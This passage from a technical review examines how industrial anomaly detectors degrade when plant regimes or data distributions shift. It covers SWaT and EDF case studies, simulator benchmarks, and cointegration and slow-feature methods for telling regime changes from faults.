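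Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the structure of the detectors and only secondarily to coincidences in the data. For instance, with thousands of pixels, the distance-based score behaves roughly like the distance from the average training image, so in pictures of wood the ordinary grain outweighs the small holes that are the real defect. The association with the pump's ambient temperature, by contrast, is present in the data. A plant detector can have both problems.

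*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) shows how a detector can fail when an irrelevant feature changes. The researchers built a simple detector that scores an image by its distance from similar training images. It reached an F1 above 0.9 on five MVTec products, but part of each score came from fine-grained noise across the whole picture, including the background. When the researchers switched to software that smooths the photographs as it shrinks them, image quality improved, but the average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defective items the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

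The smoothing removed the noise, which lowered the score of every image, good or defective, and left many defects below the limit. Resetting the limit on newly processed normal images might have recovered some of the loss. The F1 score of PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. When Kauffmann and colleagues blurred the images before detection, the F1 scores after the software change were 0.93 for the simple detector and 0.96 for PatchCore.

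The same failure could occur in a plant if a technician smoothed a flow transmitter's signal by increasing its damping. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used only images. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest extending the analysis to time series but did not do so.

### Correlations that the network adds

*Cluster-Aware Causal Mixer for Online Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Murad and Yilmaz, 2026) presents a detector for sensor data, along with a measurement called spurious correlation. Murad and Yilmaz argue that a network which feeds all its channels through one shared input layer can impose relations between channels that have little to do with each other. Their detector first groups the channels by their correlation patterns in the training data, then gives each group its own input layer.

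To test this, the paper compares the correlation between each pair of channels in the real readings with the correlation between the same pair in the network's reconstructions, using normal data from the test period. A channel's spurious correlation is the average absolute gap between the two figures. On PSM, a dataset of 25 channels from eBay's servers, grouping reduced it by an average of 28% per channel. The typical gap fell from about 0.20 to 0.13, although it grew in three channels. The average reduction was 33% on SWaT and 14% on WADI.

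These figures show that the grouped network reproduces normal correlations more faithfully, but not that it ignores coincidental ones. A network that reproduced the relation between load and ambient temperature perfectly would have a spurious correlation of zero, and it would still raise a false alarm on the first night of heavy running. The word "causal" in the title means only that the output at any moment depends on present and past readings, not future ones.

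The effect on detection was also modest. Grouping raised the best F1 on SWaT from 0.865 to 0.883, and on PSM from 0.703 to 0.716. Murad and Yilmaz also formed the groups from only the first 40% of the training data, and the F1 hardly changed. That is a mild test, because the rest of the training data comes from the same run of normal operation. For SWaT, they had set two channels to zero before training because those channels behaved inconsistently between the training and test data. An engineer setting up a detector for a working plant can't do this, because the data that would reveal the inconsistency don't exist yet.

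## How much do detectors degrade on data from real and simulated plants?

Many SWaT channels shift between the training and test data, not only the two that Murad and Yilmaz set to zero. *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (Turrin, Erba and colleagues, 2020) compared normal readings from different recordings of SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. In SWaT, 19 of 25 sensors had a clearly different distribution in the test data, although the training and test data come from the same 11-day run.

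### Shifts between recordings

Turrin and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of readings from one sensor. For any value x, let F₁(x) be the share of readings in the first recording that lie at or below x, and F₂(x) the same share in the second. The test score is the largest gap between the two:

D = the maximum over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. When the pump's load setpoint moves from 50 to 65, the cumulative distributions of the old and new readings differ most at 57.5. About 93% of the old readings lie below that value but only 7% of the new ones, so D is 0.87.

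A sensor passes if its score is below 0.20. For Gaussian readings with a constant spread, this lets the average move by about half a standard deviation. (Turrin and colleagues also required a p-value above 0.05. Applied to several days of one-second readings, that would fail nearly every sensor, so the 0.20 limit probably decided the published counts.)

They also compared the actuators' positions. They defined a plant's state as all its actuator values at one moment, so a plant whose three pumps are on, off and on is in state (1, 0, 1). Sensor readings should depend on the state, because a tank fills when its inlet pump runs and drains when its outlet pump runs. For each pair of recordings, they counted how many of the second recording's states had occurred in the first. Then they repeated the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test within each shared state and averaged each sensor's scores.

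| Recordings compared | Sensors that pass | States of the second found in the first | Sensors that pass within shared states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 2015 training and 2015 test | 6 of 25 | 53% | 0 of 25 |
| SWaT, 2015 training and 2017 normal run | 2 of 25 | under 0.01% | 6 of 25 |
| SWaT, 2015 training and 2020 normal run | 0 of 25 | under 0.01% | 3 of 25 |
| WADI, training and test | 69 of 84 | 83% | 18 of 84 |
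| BATADAL, original training and test | 30 of 31 | 97% | 10 of 31 |

Across all pairs of BATADAL versions, between 25 and 31 of the 31 sensors passed.

Comparing readings within shared states made the results for WADI and BATADAL much worse, even though it should have removed differences caused by the plant spending more time in some states than in others. Part of that drop is probably an artefact, because a state that lasts a few seconds counts as much in the average as one that lasts for hours. Even two samples of 20 readings from the same distribution have an average score of about 0.25, which is a fail.

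Turrin and colleagues offer several reasons for SWaT's poor results. The test bed stays unstable for a long time after an attack, and the dataset labels those readings as normal, so they remained in the data after the team removed the rows labelled as attacks. In later years, the plant may have run differently, and its sensors may have degraded. The actuator data also changed after 2015, when a new value, 2, was added to the existing codes. A single new code makes the whole state count as different, so the near-zero overlap with later years may partly reflect the change in coding. BATADAL is a simulation and has less noise, but WADI is a physical test bed like SWaT and most of its sensors pass, so physical hardware alone does not explain SWaT's results.

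*Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* compares 2015 readings from one SWaT tank level sensor, LIT401, with readings from a 2020 event called CISS2020-OL. The mean rose from 0.42 to 0.53 and the variance from 0.248 to 0.37. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value was 0, but that mostly reflects the number of readings. If the readings were Gaussian, 99% limits set on the 2015 data would flag about 4% of the 2020 readings. This is four times the intended rate but far below the 66% that the pump's load check reached after its setpoint moved.

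Using a different definition of shift, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) found it in 73 of 200 multivariate series from 17 public datasets in *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* These included 23 of the 25 series from GHL, an industrial sensor dataset, and one of the two from SWaT. Only about 2% of SWaT's channels shifted by their definition, whereas 76% of its sensors failed Turrin and colleagues' test. The amount of shift found in a test bed therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

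Neither comparison measures false alarms. Turrin and colleagues infer that unstable sensors could cause them, but ran no detector. The inference is reasonable, though the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect. If the mean of a Gaussian sensor shifts by just over half a standard deviation, the sensor fails the test, but the share of its readings outside 99% limits rises only from 1% to about 2%. If its standard deviation doubles instead, the score is only 0.16 and the sensor passes, but 20% of its readings fall outside the limits.

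Turrin and colleagues also point out that published detectors on these datasets rarely find more than 70% of the anomalies. Shift in normal data lowers this detection rate only indirectly, for example when engineers loosen the limits to suppress false alarms.

### False alarm rates before and after a change

A direct way to measure degradation is to fix a detector and its limits, then compare its false alarm rate on normal data before and after a change. This is easy in simulation. Zhang, Zhou and Chen reported an average false alarm rate of 44% after a simulated change of regime. Islam and Carden reported nine alarms on nine moves between Tennessee Eastman regimes, which would count as false alarms if the plant had scheduled those moves.

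A study can use data from several regimes without testing for shift. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) uses Tennessee Eastman simulations of six regimes, each with 3,840 samples that summarize 20 hours of operation. It trains and tests detectors within one regime at a time and leaves transfer between regimes to other work. Its scores therefore measure how well detectors separate faults from normal data within each regime, not how they perform when the regime changes. Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, found a similar gap in research on attacks. A systematic survey of that field found few efforts to transfer methods between kinds of plant and little attention to how an operator should choose and deploy a detector.

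Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, simulated a change in sensor noise to test a detector based on canonical-variate analysis, a relative of PCA that finds the combinations of recent readings that best predict the next ones. They set the detector's T² and SPE limits on separate normal data so that together they flagged 3% of samples. After the noise level changed, the false alarm rate could rise above 3%. Because they controlled the change, there is little doubt that it caused the increase. They recommend recalibrating the limits periodically.

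The same work contains a counterexample from a real plant. Ma and colleagues set limits using the first year of records from the Hill of Towie wind farm, and the false alarm rate in each year stayed between 1.3% and 4.2%, or roughly two to six flagged samples a day at one sample every ten minutes. The limits may have held because a full year of training data covers every season and most wind speeds. However, the test did not measure detection, so it does not show that the limits stayed useful. Limits wide enough to cover every season can also hide faults.

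Even a stable false alarm rate per sample can produce too many alarms. In records from three other wind farms, Ma and colleagues tested four monitors with false alarm rates between 2.3% and 3.0%, and raised an alarm whenever any of them exceeded its limits for three samples in a row. This rule raised an alarm in 43 of 45 periods leading up to a fault, but also in 74% of healthy periods of the same length, because the records are long. Requiring ten samples in a row reduced the share of healthy periods with an alarm to 50%, but also reduced the share of faults found from 96% to 82%.

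They then used these records to test a second model, which classifies alarms as physical faults or attacks. Both the attacks and the data used to set the threshold were synthetic. The model still ranked the cases well when moved to a new plant, with an AUROC of 0.941. But at the original threshold it labelled nearly every case an attack, which gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for the two classes) of 0.500, the same as guessing. When they reset the threshold using only normal data from each plant, balanced accuracy rose to 0.813.

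### Field reports from EDF

EDF, France's largest electricity producer, has reported on detectors in two of its own settings. In the first, the detector checks production forecasts rather than live sensor readings. Each day EDF forecasts the next day's operation of its power plants and reservoirs as series of 48 half-hourly values, and there are too many series for experts to check by hand. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMIS, a system that scores each daily series against about three years of history and sends experts a short list of the most unusual.

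TAMIS computes 20 features of each series, such as its maximum and the largest jump between neighbouring values. One detector measures how rare each feature value is in the past record, and another measures how far it lies beyond past extremes. A third model, trained on labelled anomalies, combines the two measurements.

Vautier and colleagues report that events unlike the training data caused most of TAMIS's false positives. This is the closest the field evidence comes to linking shift with false alarms in daily use. But it is an operational observation, and they give neither a count nor a procedure for deciding which events were unlike the training data. A high score marks a series as unusual, so experts reviewing a false positive will often find something new about it. A stronger test would also count how often unfamiliar events raised no alarm.

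To test the effect of moving to other data, TAMIS was trained on one set of 5,813 labelled days from thermal and hydroelectric plants, then applied unchanged to separate sets from each kind of plant. Detection was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all possible control limits. On this measure, a detector that ranks days at random scores roughly the share of days that are anomalous.

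TAMIS scored 0.837 on data like its training set. On the hydroelectric set, it scored above 0.5, while the detector based on rarity alone fell from 0.764 to about 0.2. On the thermal set, TAMIS's score fell by about 34%, and that of the detector based on past extremes by 53%.

The hydroelectric result is better evidence than the thermal one that distribution shift lowered the scores. About 11% of the hydroelectric days are anomalous, compared with 5% in the original set, so a random ranking would score higher on the hydroelectric set, yet the detectors scored lower. In the thermal set, only 12 of 578 days (2%) are anomalous, which alone lowers the expected score, and ranking one or two anomalies differently would change it noticeably. The comparison is also between different sets of equipment, so it does not show what happens when one plant changes its regime.

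EDF's second report concerns cooling water at a nuclear site in south-west France. The site's four reactors draw water from an estuary through filters, and leaves carried by the rivers sometimes clog the filters and force an automatic shutdown. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the survey of 200 series, tests 29 detectors on hourly data from April 1996 to June 2021. The 13 channels include the pressure drop across each reactor's filters, wind speed, water levels and the flow of two rivers. The detectors trained on the first quarter of the record, about six years. In total, 20 clogging events shut down a reactor, and the researchers grouped them into six periods.

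Some false positives appeared near the top of many detectors' scores. Two of them, on 20 July 2012 and 4 July 2013, coincided with scheduled shutdowns of reactor 1. A scheduled shutdown is a permitted regime, so these would be the kind of false alarm that a change of regime should cause. Parrino and colleagues offer this only as a potential explanation. Reactors shut down regularly for refuelling, so the training years presumably contained several shutdowns, which gives some reason to doubt it. It is unclear why the detectors agreed on these two.

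A third shared false positive, on 20 March 2007, occurred when high river flow preceded a peak spring tide, which is ideal for clogging. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have acted in time to prevent a shutdown. If so, the detectors correctly flagged a clogging risk, and the alarm counts as false only because no shutdown occurred. Most detectors missed the isolated clogging events, although a large majority found the two most obvious clusters. EDF does not use any of the 29 methods operationally.

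### Scores on simulated and real plants

In two benchmarks from 2026, detectors did much worse on a real plant than on the Tennessee Eastman simulator. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detection methods on the simulator and on three datasets from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. Average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the distillation plant, and the best F1 on any of the three real datasets was 0.718.

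The real scores may be even weaker than they look. In the plant's water runs, 25% of the test samples are anomalous. A detector that flagged every sample would have an ordinary F1 of 0.40, and the 30 methods averaged 0.43. In the butanol runs, where 41% of samples are anomalous, flagging everything would give 0.58, which is above the average of 0.54. (This is a rough comparison, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that scores the overlap between flagged and true intervals.)

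Distribution shift does not explain the drop in performance from the simulator to the real plant, because Hartung and colleagues trained each method separately on each dataset and kept only steady operation, removing start-ups and shutdowns. They give three other reasons: faults in the real plant develop gradually, whereas the simulator's standard faults are sudden steps; controllers compensate for faults and so hide them; and the real sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier. They also note that the standard simulation represents a single operating point, whereas a real plant changes grade and load. A detector's score on the simulation therefore doesn't measure how well it handles regime changes.

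*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors on a real and a simulated plant at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one sample every 30 seconds. The real plant is a 143-channel liquid sodium test loop at a research facility, and the simulated plant is the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Blakely trained each detector separately on each plant, then added artificial disturbances to recorded normal data. The same software generated the disturbances for both plants and scaled them to the range of each channel.

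The table gives the detection rate for the seven disturbances that can occur in both plants, at the second of four severity levels. Each figure is for the best detector in its group. The classical group contains T², PCA reconstruction, isolation forest (which scores each sample by how easily random splits separate it from the rest) and change-point detection. The neural group contains an autoencoder and a forecaster.

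| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation added to flows | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Linked channels moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
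| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The classical detectors lost almost all their ability to find the flow oscillation, but their rates on the other six disturbances did not change. The neural detectors did worse on the plant for five of the seven disturbances, and their best rate there was 0.12. Blakely also tested detectors that first estimate a causal graph. The best reached 1.00 on five of the seven disturbances in the simulator but on only one in the plant. However, the computation they required limited these detectors to 20 to 30 channels, so their input may not have included the disturbed channels.

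Hartung and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with the best neural methods ahead of the best classical ones on every pilot-plant dataset. They tuned each method for up to 24 hours, while Blakely used one fixed configuration per detector on both plants. They also tested on physical faults, whereas Blakely altered recorded readings. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and neither benchmark shows which family is better in a working plant.

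Shift between training and use cannot explain the fall in Blakely's results either, because the test windows came from inside the training period. Each detector scored a disturbed stretch of data against the same stretch without the disturbance. Blakely does not identify the cause. One possibility is that the real record contains more ordinary variation than the simulated one. Of the real record's segments, 96.4% are steady operation and 3.4% are transitions, and a limit that only one normal sample in a thousand may exceed depends on the most extreme normal samples. A few unusual hours in the training record could therefore raise the limit and hide disturbances, much as pooling two regimes hid the pump's control fault.

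Change-point detection scores how fast readings are changing, so adding a constant offset to a channel leaves its score the same. On the plant, its AUROC was 0.500, or chance, on the disturbance that moves linked channels together. This insensitivity to offsets would be useful during a change of regime, because a new setpoint should disturb the detector only while the plant is moving, whereas T² can stay above its limit until someone refits the model.

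Blakely expects the ranking of linear models and neural networks to reverse in a plant that changes regime often, since a fixed linear model would fit such a plant poorly and a neural network could learn a different pattern for each regime. Blakely's experiment does not test this, because the plant's record has no start-ups or shutdowns and very few transitions.

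## How can a change of regime be told apart from a fault?

Sometimes the readings alone are not enough to tell a change of regime from a fault. Suppose the plant records only a pump's load, and the reading moves from 50 to 65. The operators may have raised the setpoint, or the sensor may have drifted while the pump kept running at 50. If the readings vary around 65 in the same way in both cases, their distributions are identical. Any rule based only on these readings then raises an alarm equally often for the sensor drift and for the setpoint change.

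Recording the flow F as well separates these two explanations, because F − 2L stays near zero after a setpoint change but falls to about −30 after a drift. This check does not rule out a faulty controller that really has driven the pump to 65, which would be detectable only by knowing the setpoint.

Setpoints and production schedules are the most direct extra information, because they show what the operators intended. Islam and Carden therefore write their detector as a function f(x, m) of the reading x and the regime m. *Change-Point Detection in Industrial Data Streams based on Online Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) also uses the control inputs. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) assumes that the detector is given the regime at every moment. For regimes missing from the training data, it also assumes that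 a machine judged healthy just before a switch is still healthy just after it. This assumption fails if the switch causes the fault, for example if a worn bearing seizes under a higher load.

The other sources of evidence are additional variables, time and plant knowledge. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) notes that the dynamics of intended changes differ subtly from those of real upsets, which is why time helps. Plant knowledge covers facts that no sensor records, such as a delivery of different coal. Cointegration analysis mainly uses the relations between variables, and slow feature analysis mainly uses time.

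### Cointegration analysis

Over several months, a pump's load may follow demand without returning to any fixed level. Limits on the load soon go out of date, but if the flow F stays close to twice the load L, F − 2L stays near zero. Non-stationary series are cointegrated if some weighted sum of them is stationary. Cointegration analysis, a method from econometrics, searches data from normal operation for such sums, and a monitor then checks them.

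For two variables, *TimeBridge* (2024) describes the two-step Engle-Granger procedure. The first step fits a line by least squares:

Fₜ = α + βLₜ + εₜ

For the pump, β comes out close to 2, and the residual ε is close to the noise e. The second step tests whether the residual is stationary, by regressing its changes on its previous value:

Δεₜ = γεₜ₋₁ + (effects of earlier changes) + noise

If γ is zero, the residual has no tendency to return to its average. If γ is negative, a high residual tends to fall and a low one to rise. The pump's noise is independent from minute to minute, so γ is −1 and a deviation disappears, on average, by the next sample. The second step matters because regressing one wandering series on another often gives a good fit even when the two are unrelated.

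Johansen's method handles many variables at once. It models the changes in the list of readings x as

Δxₜ = Υ(Bᵀxₜ₋₁) + (effects of earlier changes) + noise

Each column of B holds the weights of one stationary sum, and the entries of Υ measure how strongly each variable responds when that sum is off its average. The method first removes the effects of earlier changes from both the current changes and the previous readings. It then finds the weighted sums of the previous readings that best predict the current changes, because the process pulls those sums back towards their average. A statistical test determines how many to keep. The pump has one such sum, F − 2L.

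The monitoring software computes these sums for each new sample, adds their squares, and compares the total with a control limit set from the normal record. PCA gave nearly the same check on the pump, but it selects sums with little variance. A sum can vary little during the training weeks and still drift later, and cointegration analysis is designed to reject such sums.

The Engle-Granger test does not reject every coincidence, however. For the fouled heat exchanger and the ageing pH probe described earlier, a weighted difference between the two readings cancels most of the shared trend and leaves mainly noise, so the pair would pass easily. A stationary sum is evidence that a relation held during the training record, but it does not show that physics guarantees the relation.

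### Stationary subspace analysis

Stationary subspace analysis searches for stable sums differently, by treating the readings as fixed mixtures of hidden sources, some stationary and some not. Blythe, von Bünau and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis*, divide the record into stretches called epochs and compute the mean and covariance of the readings in each. An optimizer then finds the weighted sums whose mean and covariance differ least between epochs. If the pump's setpoint is 50 in some epochs and 65 in others, it finds F − 2L. Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi (2019), in *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes*, derive formal tests for how many such sums exist.

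Blythe and colleagues instead focused on the directions that change most, because a change is easiest to find there. They tested this on seven vibration channels from two identical pumps, one with pitted gears, splicing stretches from both into one record of 10,000 time points. Removing the stationary directions made a standard change-point detector more accurate, but only when they removed at least three, and their own stationarity test supported removing just two.

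The pump in that record only changed between healthy and damaged. In a plant whose load also changes, the directions that change most would probably reflect changes in load. The method also ignores the order of samples within an epoch, so it misses a fault that makes a reading oscillate faster without altering its mean or covariance.

### Cointegration in a coal mill

The relation between readings can itself change slowly, so Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2021), in *Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation*, re-estimated it after every new normal sample. They tested the method on the coal pulverizing system of a 1,000-megawatt power station in Zhejiang, China, using 26 variables recorded every 20 seconds. For each of three tests, they trained on 2,000 samples, or about 11 hours of data. Each test record included a change of coal,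 which alters the relations between the variables, and ended in a real fault.

The method applies cointegration analysis to the variables that follow the station's load. One score, T_f², combines the deviations from the long-run relations with the variables that controllers hold steady. Another, T_e², measures how far the latest changes depart from those the model predicts. PCA covers whatever is left, with the usual T² and SPE.

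The engineer reads the four scores together. If T_f² exceeds its limit and the other three return to normal, the plant has entered a new regime and needs a new model. If only T² or SPE is high, there may be a fault. If all four scores are high, there is a fault.

The table compares T_e² with the T² score of an earlier cointegration method, which updated its model one block of data at a time.

| Fault | False alarm rate, earlier method | False alarm rate, T_e² | Detection rate, earlier method | Detection rate, T_e² |
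|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air baffle open too far | 0% | 2.85% | 59.31% | 99.85% |
| Faulty control card on the cold-air baffle | 20.01% | 3.76% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Cooling fan motor trip | 0.71% | 3.65% | 86.21% | 99.81% |

The new method reduced false alarms in only one of three tests. In the other two, it flagged more normal samples than the earlier method but found many more of the faulty ones. At this sampling interval, a rate of 3.76% is about 160 flagged samples a day, although Zhang and colleagues treat isolated ones as noise.

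The detection rates are for a single score, not for the rule that interprets all four together. In the test with the faulty control card, the PCA T² did not flag any faulty samples, so the four scores were never high together and the rule would never have declared a definite fault. T_f² and T_e² also jumped twice in that test. Zhang and colleagues attributed the jumps to permitted changes, one a change of coal and the other a manual adjustment, but they relied partly on the station's coal records and not on the scores alone.

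### Slow feature analysis

Slow feature analysis looks for weighted sums of the readings that change as slowly as possible. Each sum must have a variance of 1, which rules out constants, and be uncorrelated with the others. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) describes a method that first rescales and rotates the readings so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, then applies PCA to the differences between consecutive samples. The directions in which the differences vary least give the slow features, and the rest give the fast ones.

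Suppose the pump's load has a correlation of 0.99 from one minute to the next, while the noise in the flow is independent each minute. A feature with unit variance and a correlation of λ between consecutive samples has an average squared change of 2(1 − λ) from one sample to the next. That is 0.02 for the load and 2 for F − 2L, so the load is the slow feature and F − 2L is the fast one.

The monitor scores position and rate of change separately. For the load, the position score is the square of its distance from the training mean, measured in standard deviations. The rate score is the squared change since the last sample, divided by its usual average of 0.02. With Gaussian data, both have a 99% limit of about 6.6.

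If the operators raise the setpoint from 50 to 65 over half an hour, the position score ends up over its limit in 66% of samples. The rate score flags about 3% of samples during the move and returns to 1% afterwards, because the load varies around 65 as it did around 50. If a sticking valve instead makes the load swing between 44 and 56 at 3 points a minute, every reading is within the ordinary range, but the rate score is 18.

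The two scores give four cases:

| Position | Rate of change | How an engineer reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The process is in its usual regime and under control. |
| High | Normal | The process has settled somewhere new. Check the schedule, because this may be a new regime, a slow drift or a fault that the controllers have absorbed. |
| Normal | High | The readings are ordinary but move in an unusual way. Suspect a control problem, such as a sticking valve or an oscillating loop. |
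| High | High | The process is moving between regimes, or the controllers cannot contain a fault. Wait to see whether the rate score returns to normal, unless the readings approach a safety limit. |

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for monitoring multimode nonstationary processes*, tested this separation on a simulated tank heater with three combinations of level and temperature, and on a coal mill with three successive regimes. The heater's fault was a random disturbance of the level, and the mill's were an explosion inside the pulverizer, a failed air damper and an air leak. To see how an unfamiliar regime affects each score, they fitted a model to the third regime only and applied it to the first two. The table gives the false alarm rates for T² and SPE, which measure position, and for S², which measures rate of change.

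| Tested on | T² | SPE | S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, first regime | 3.6% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Heater, second regime | 100% | 74.4% | 2.4% |
| Coal mill, first regime | 66.05% | 0.29% | 9.60% |
| Coal mill, second regime | 79.63% | 0% | 0.24% |

In three of the four rows T² fails badly, while S² stays below 10%. S² also detected between 83% and 92% of the faulty samples, so it was still sensitive to faults. But it isn't always this robust. On S², a model fitted only to the heater's second regime flagged 21.8% of normal samples in the first regime and 20.0% of faulty ones, which makes the score useless there.

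Zhang and colleagues' method learns the regimes in turn and keeps the parameters that mattered most in earlier regimes from changing much. After the method had learned all three regimes, S² had false alarm rates of 0.2% to 1.6% on the heater and 0.88% to 10.89% on the coal mill. It detected at least 98% of faulty samples on the heater and 88% to 95% on the mill. On the mill, PCA with the same kind of updating detected over 99% of faulty samples, with false alarm rates of at most 2.44%. These faults were evidently easy to detect, and the rate score's advantage is in interpretation.

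The experiment did not test that interpretation directly. The researchers supplied samples from each new regime that were already known to be normal, so the figures do not show how often the monitor would mistake a fault for a new regime. They acknowledge that a step fault and a normal drift can both produce a high position score with a normal rate score, and that someone must then use prior knowledge to tell them apart.

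Researchers have since put the same ideas to other uses. *TimeBridge* builds cointegration into a neural forecaster. *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process* (2026) applies slow feature analysis to statistics computed from the signal, such as its changing variance, to recover a hidden parameter that drifts slowly. This would help with a mechanism that changes gradually, if at least one of the statistics responds to the change.

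### Testing whether a change is real

Change-point algorithms divide a record into stretches with different distributions, but they can place boundaries where nothing has changed. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test called CHASM that accepts or rejects each proposed boundary, a step called authorization.

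CHASM splits the 200 samples before the boundary into two halves and resamples them 1,000 times to estimate how much a statistic, such as the average, differs between two stretches when nothing has changed. It then compares the 200 samples before the boundary with the 200 after it. The change is significant if the difference is above the 95% limit of the resampled differences. CHASM repeats this test for spread, shape, correlation between variables and overall distance between distributions, using the variable or pair of variables with the largest difference for each statistic. It keeps the boundary if any statistic changes significantly.

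In simulations with several true changes, a standard algorithm's count of boundaries was off by an average of 46%. After CHASM removed the insignificant boundaries, the error was 2%. These figures don't measure whether the boundaries were in the right positions. On Gaussian data with no change, none of the individual statistics gave a false positive in 100 trials, although each was set to allow a 5% false positive rate. One likely reason is that the halves contain only 100 samples each, so the differences between them are noisier than those between full windows, which makes the limit too high.

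A high limit makes the test miss more changes. When the correlation between two variables rose from 0 to 0.5, with smaller rises in two other pairs, the test found the change in 96% of trials with three variables but only 43% with 25. CHASM also assumes that successive samples are independent. Plant readings usually aren't independent, so ordinary slow variation could produce a significant result.

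Witulska and colleagues applied the test to a natural gas compressor, using 7,694 one-minute samples of three process variables selected by experts. Four changes were significant. Three matched the start of damage, further damage, and the monitoring system's detection of the fault, which was followed by the repair. The fourth coincided with a permitted change in the level control mode. The test can therefore reduce the number of changes an engineer has to investigate, but a significant change is not necessarily a fault.

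### When the relation changes between regimes

Monitoring F − 2L fails when the relation between F and L changes, as it did with the thicker liquid. The coal mill has the same problem whenever the type of coal changes, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their cointegration model from scratch for each type. Until the new model is ready, the mill is monitored with one that no longer fits the process.

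Bridge monitoring has a similar problem, since temperature changes a bridge's vibration as damage does. *A topological analysis of cointegrated data* (2022) cites versions of cointegration that switch between relations or allow nonlinear ones. But according to *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026), most methods for removing environmental effects assume that the environment changes only the average reading. The paper's own method lets the covariance depend on the environment too, and is applied to records from a railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium. The equivalent in a plant would be to widen the limits on F − 2L in regimes where the flow is noisier.

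Fitting a separate model to each regime partly solves the problem. *IIoT-Enabled Health Monitoring for Integrated Heat Pump System* (2021) does this with a slow feature model for each operating pattern of a heat pump. The method needs data from every pattern, and when readings match none of them, it is still unclear whether the cause is a new regime or a fault.

### When a controller hides the fault

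Controllers are designed to bring readings back to their setpoints, and they do so after many faults. In an example from *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018), the position scores of slow feature analysis stayed high after an injected fault, while the rate score rose and then returned to normal. The variables in the monitored group settled after about ten hours. By the rules for reading the scores, this pattern indicates a normal change of regime, although a fault caused it.

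The pump can produce the same error. Suppose a flow controller holds F at 100, and a leak upstream of the flow meter takes 6 units. The controller raises the load to 53, within the load's ordinary range, and the flow reading returns to 100. F − 2L then stays at −6, and neither F nor L is moving unusually. If the plant had switched to the thicker liquid instead, the controller would have raised the load to about 52.6, and F − 2L would be about −5.3.

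The flow is too noisy for the level of F − 2L alone to distinguish these two cases reliably. A second flow meter further upstream could reveal the leak, as could a production schedule that lists no change of liquid.

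## Can a detector be updated as the process changes?

Suppose the production schedule confirms that the pump has switched to the thicker liquid. F − 2L now averages about −5, and limits of ±2.6 flag 98% of normal samples. An engineer can move the limits, refit the model on data collected since the switch, or install software that continuously adjusts the model.

The smallest update is to move the alarm limit. If the engineer resets it to the 99th percentile of the new absolute values of F − 2L, it rises to about 7.6 and the false alarm rate returns to 1%. But the model is still F = 2L. If the flow meter later starts to read 6 units too high, F − 2L moves to about +1, which is closer to zero than in healthy operation, and the monitor flags almost nothing. A check refitted to F − 1.9L would register the same error as a shift of six standard deviations.

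### When only the limit is wrong

A detector needs only a new limit when the shift raises every score by about the same amount. Suppose normal scores average 0 and faulty ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 12% of the samples are faulty. With a limit at the 99th percentile of normal scores, F1 is 0.94. If a change of regime then adds 3 to every score, AUROC stays at 0.998 because the samples keep the same order, but 75% of normal samples are now over the limit and F1 falls to 0.27. Raising the limit by 3 brings F1 back to 0.94.

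The SWaT results in *CANDI* look like a case of this. An autoencoder trained on the normal data had an AUROC of 0.83 on the test data but an F1 of only 0.29, compared with 0.22 for flagging every sample. Setting the threshold at the 95th, 99th or 99.5th percentile of normal validation scores barely changed the F1, which would be expected if most normal scores had risen above all three thresholds.

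The same detector had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.72, so at least one limit must give an F1 of about 0.57 or more. A better limit alone would therefore have nearly doubled the F1, but it is hard to find one without labelled faults.

### Conformal calibration

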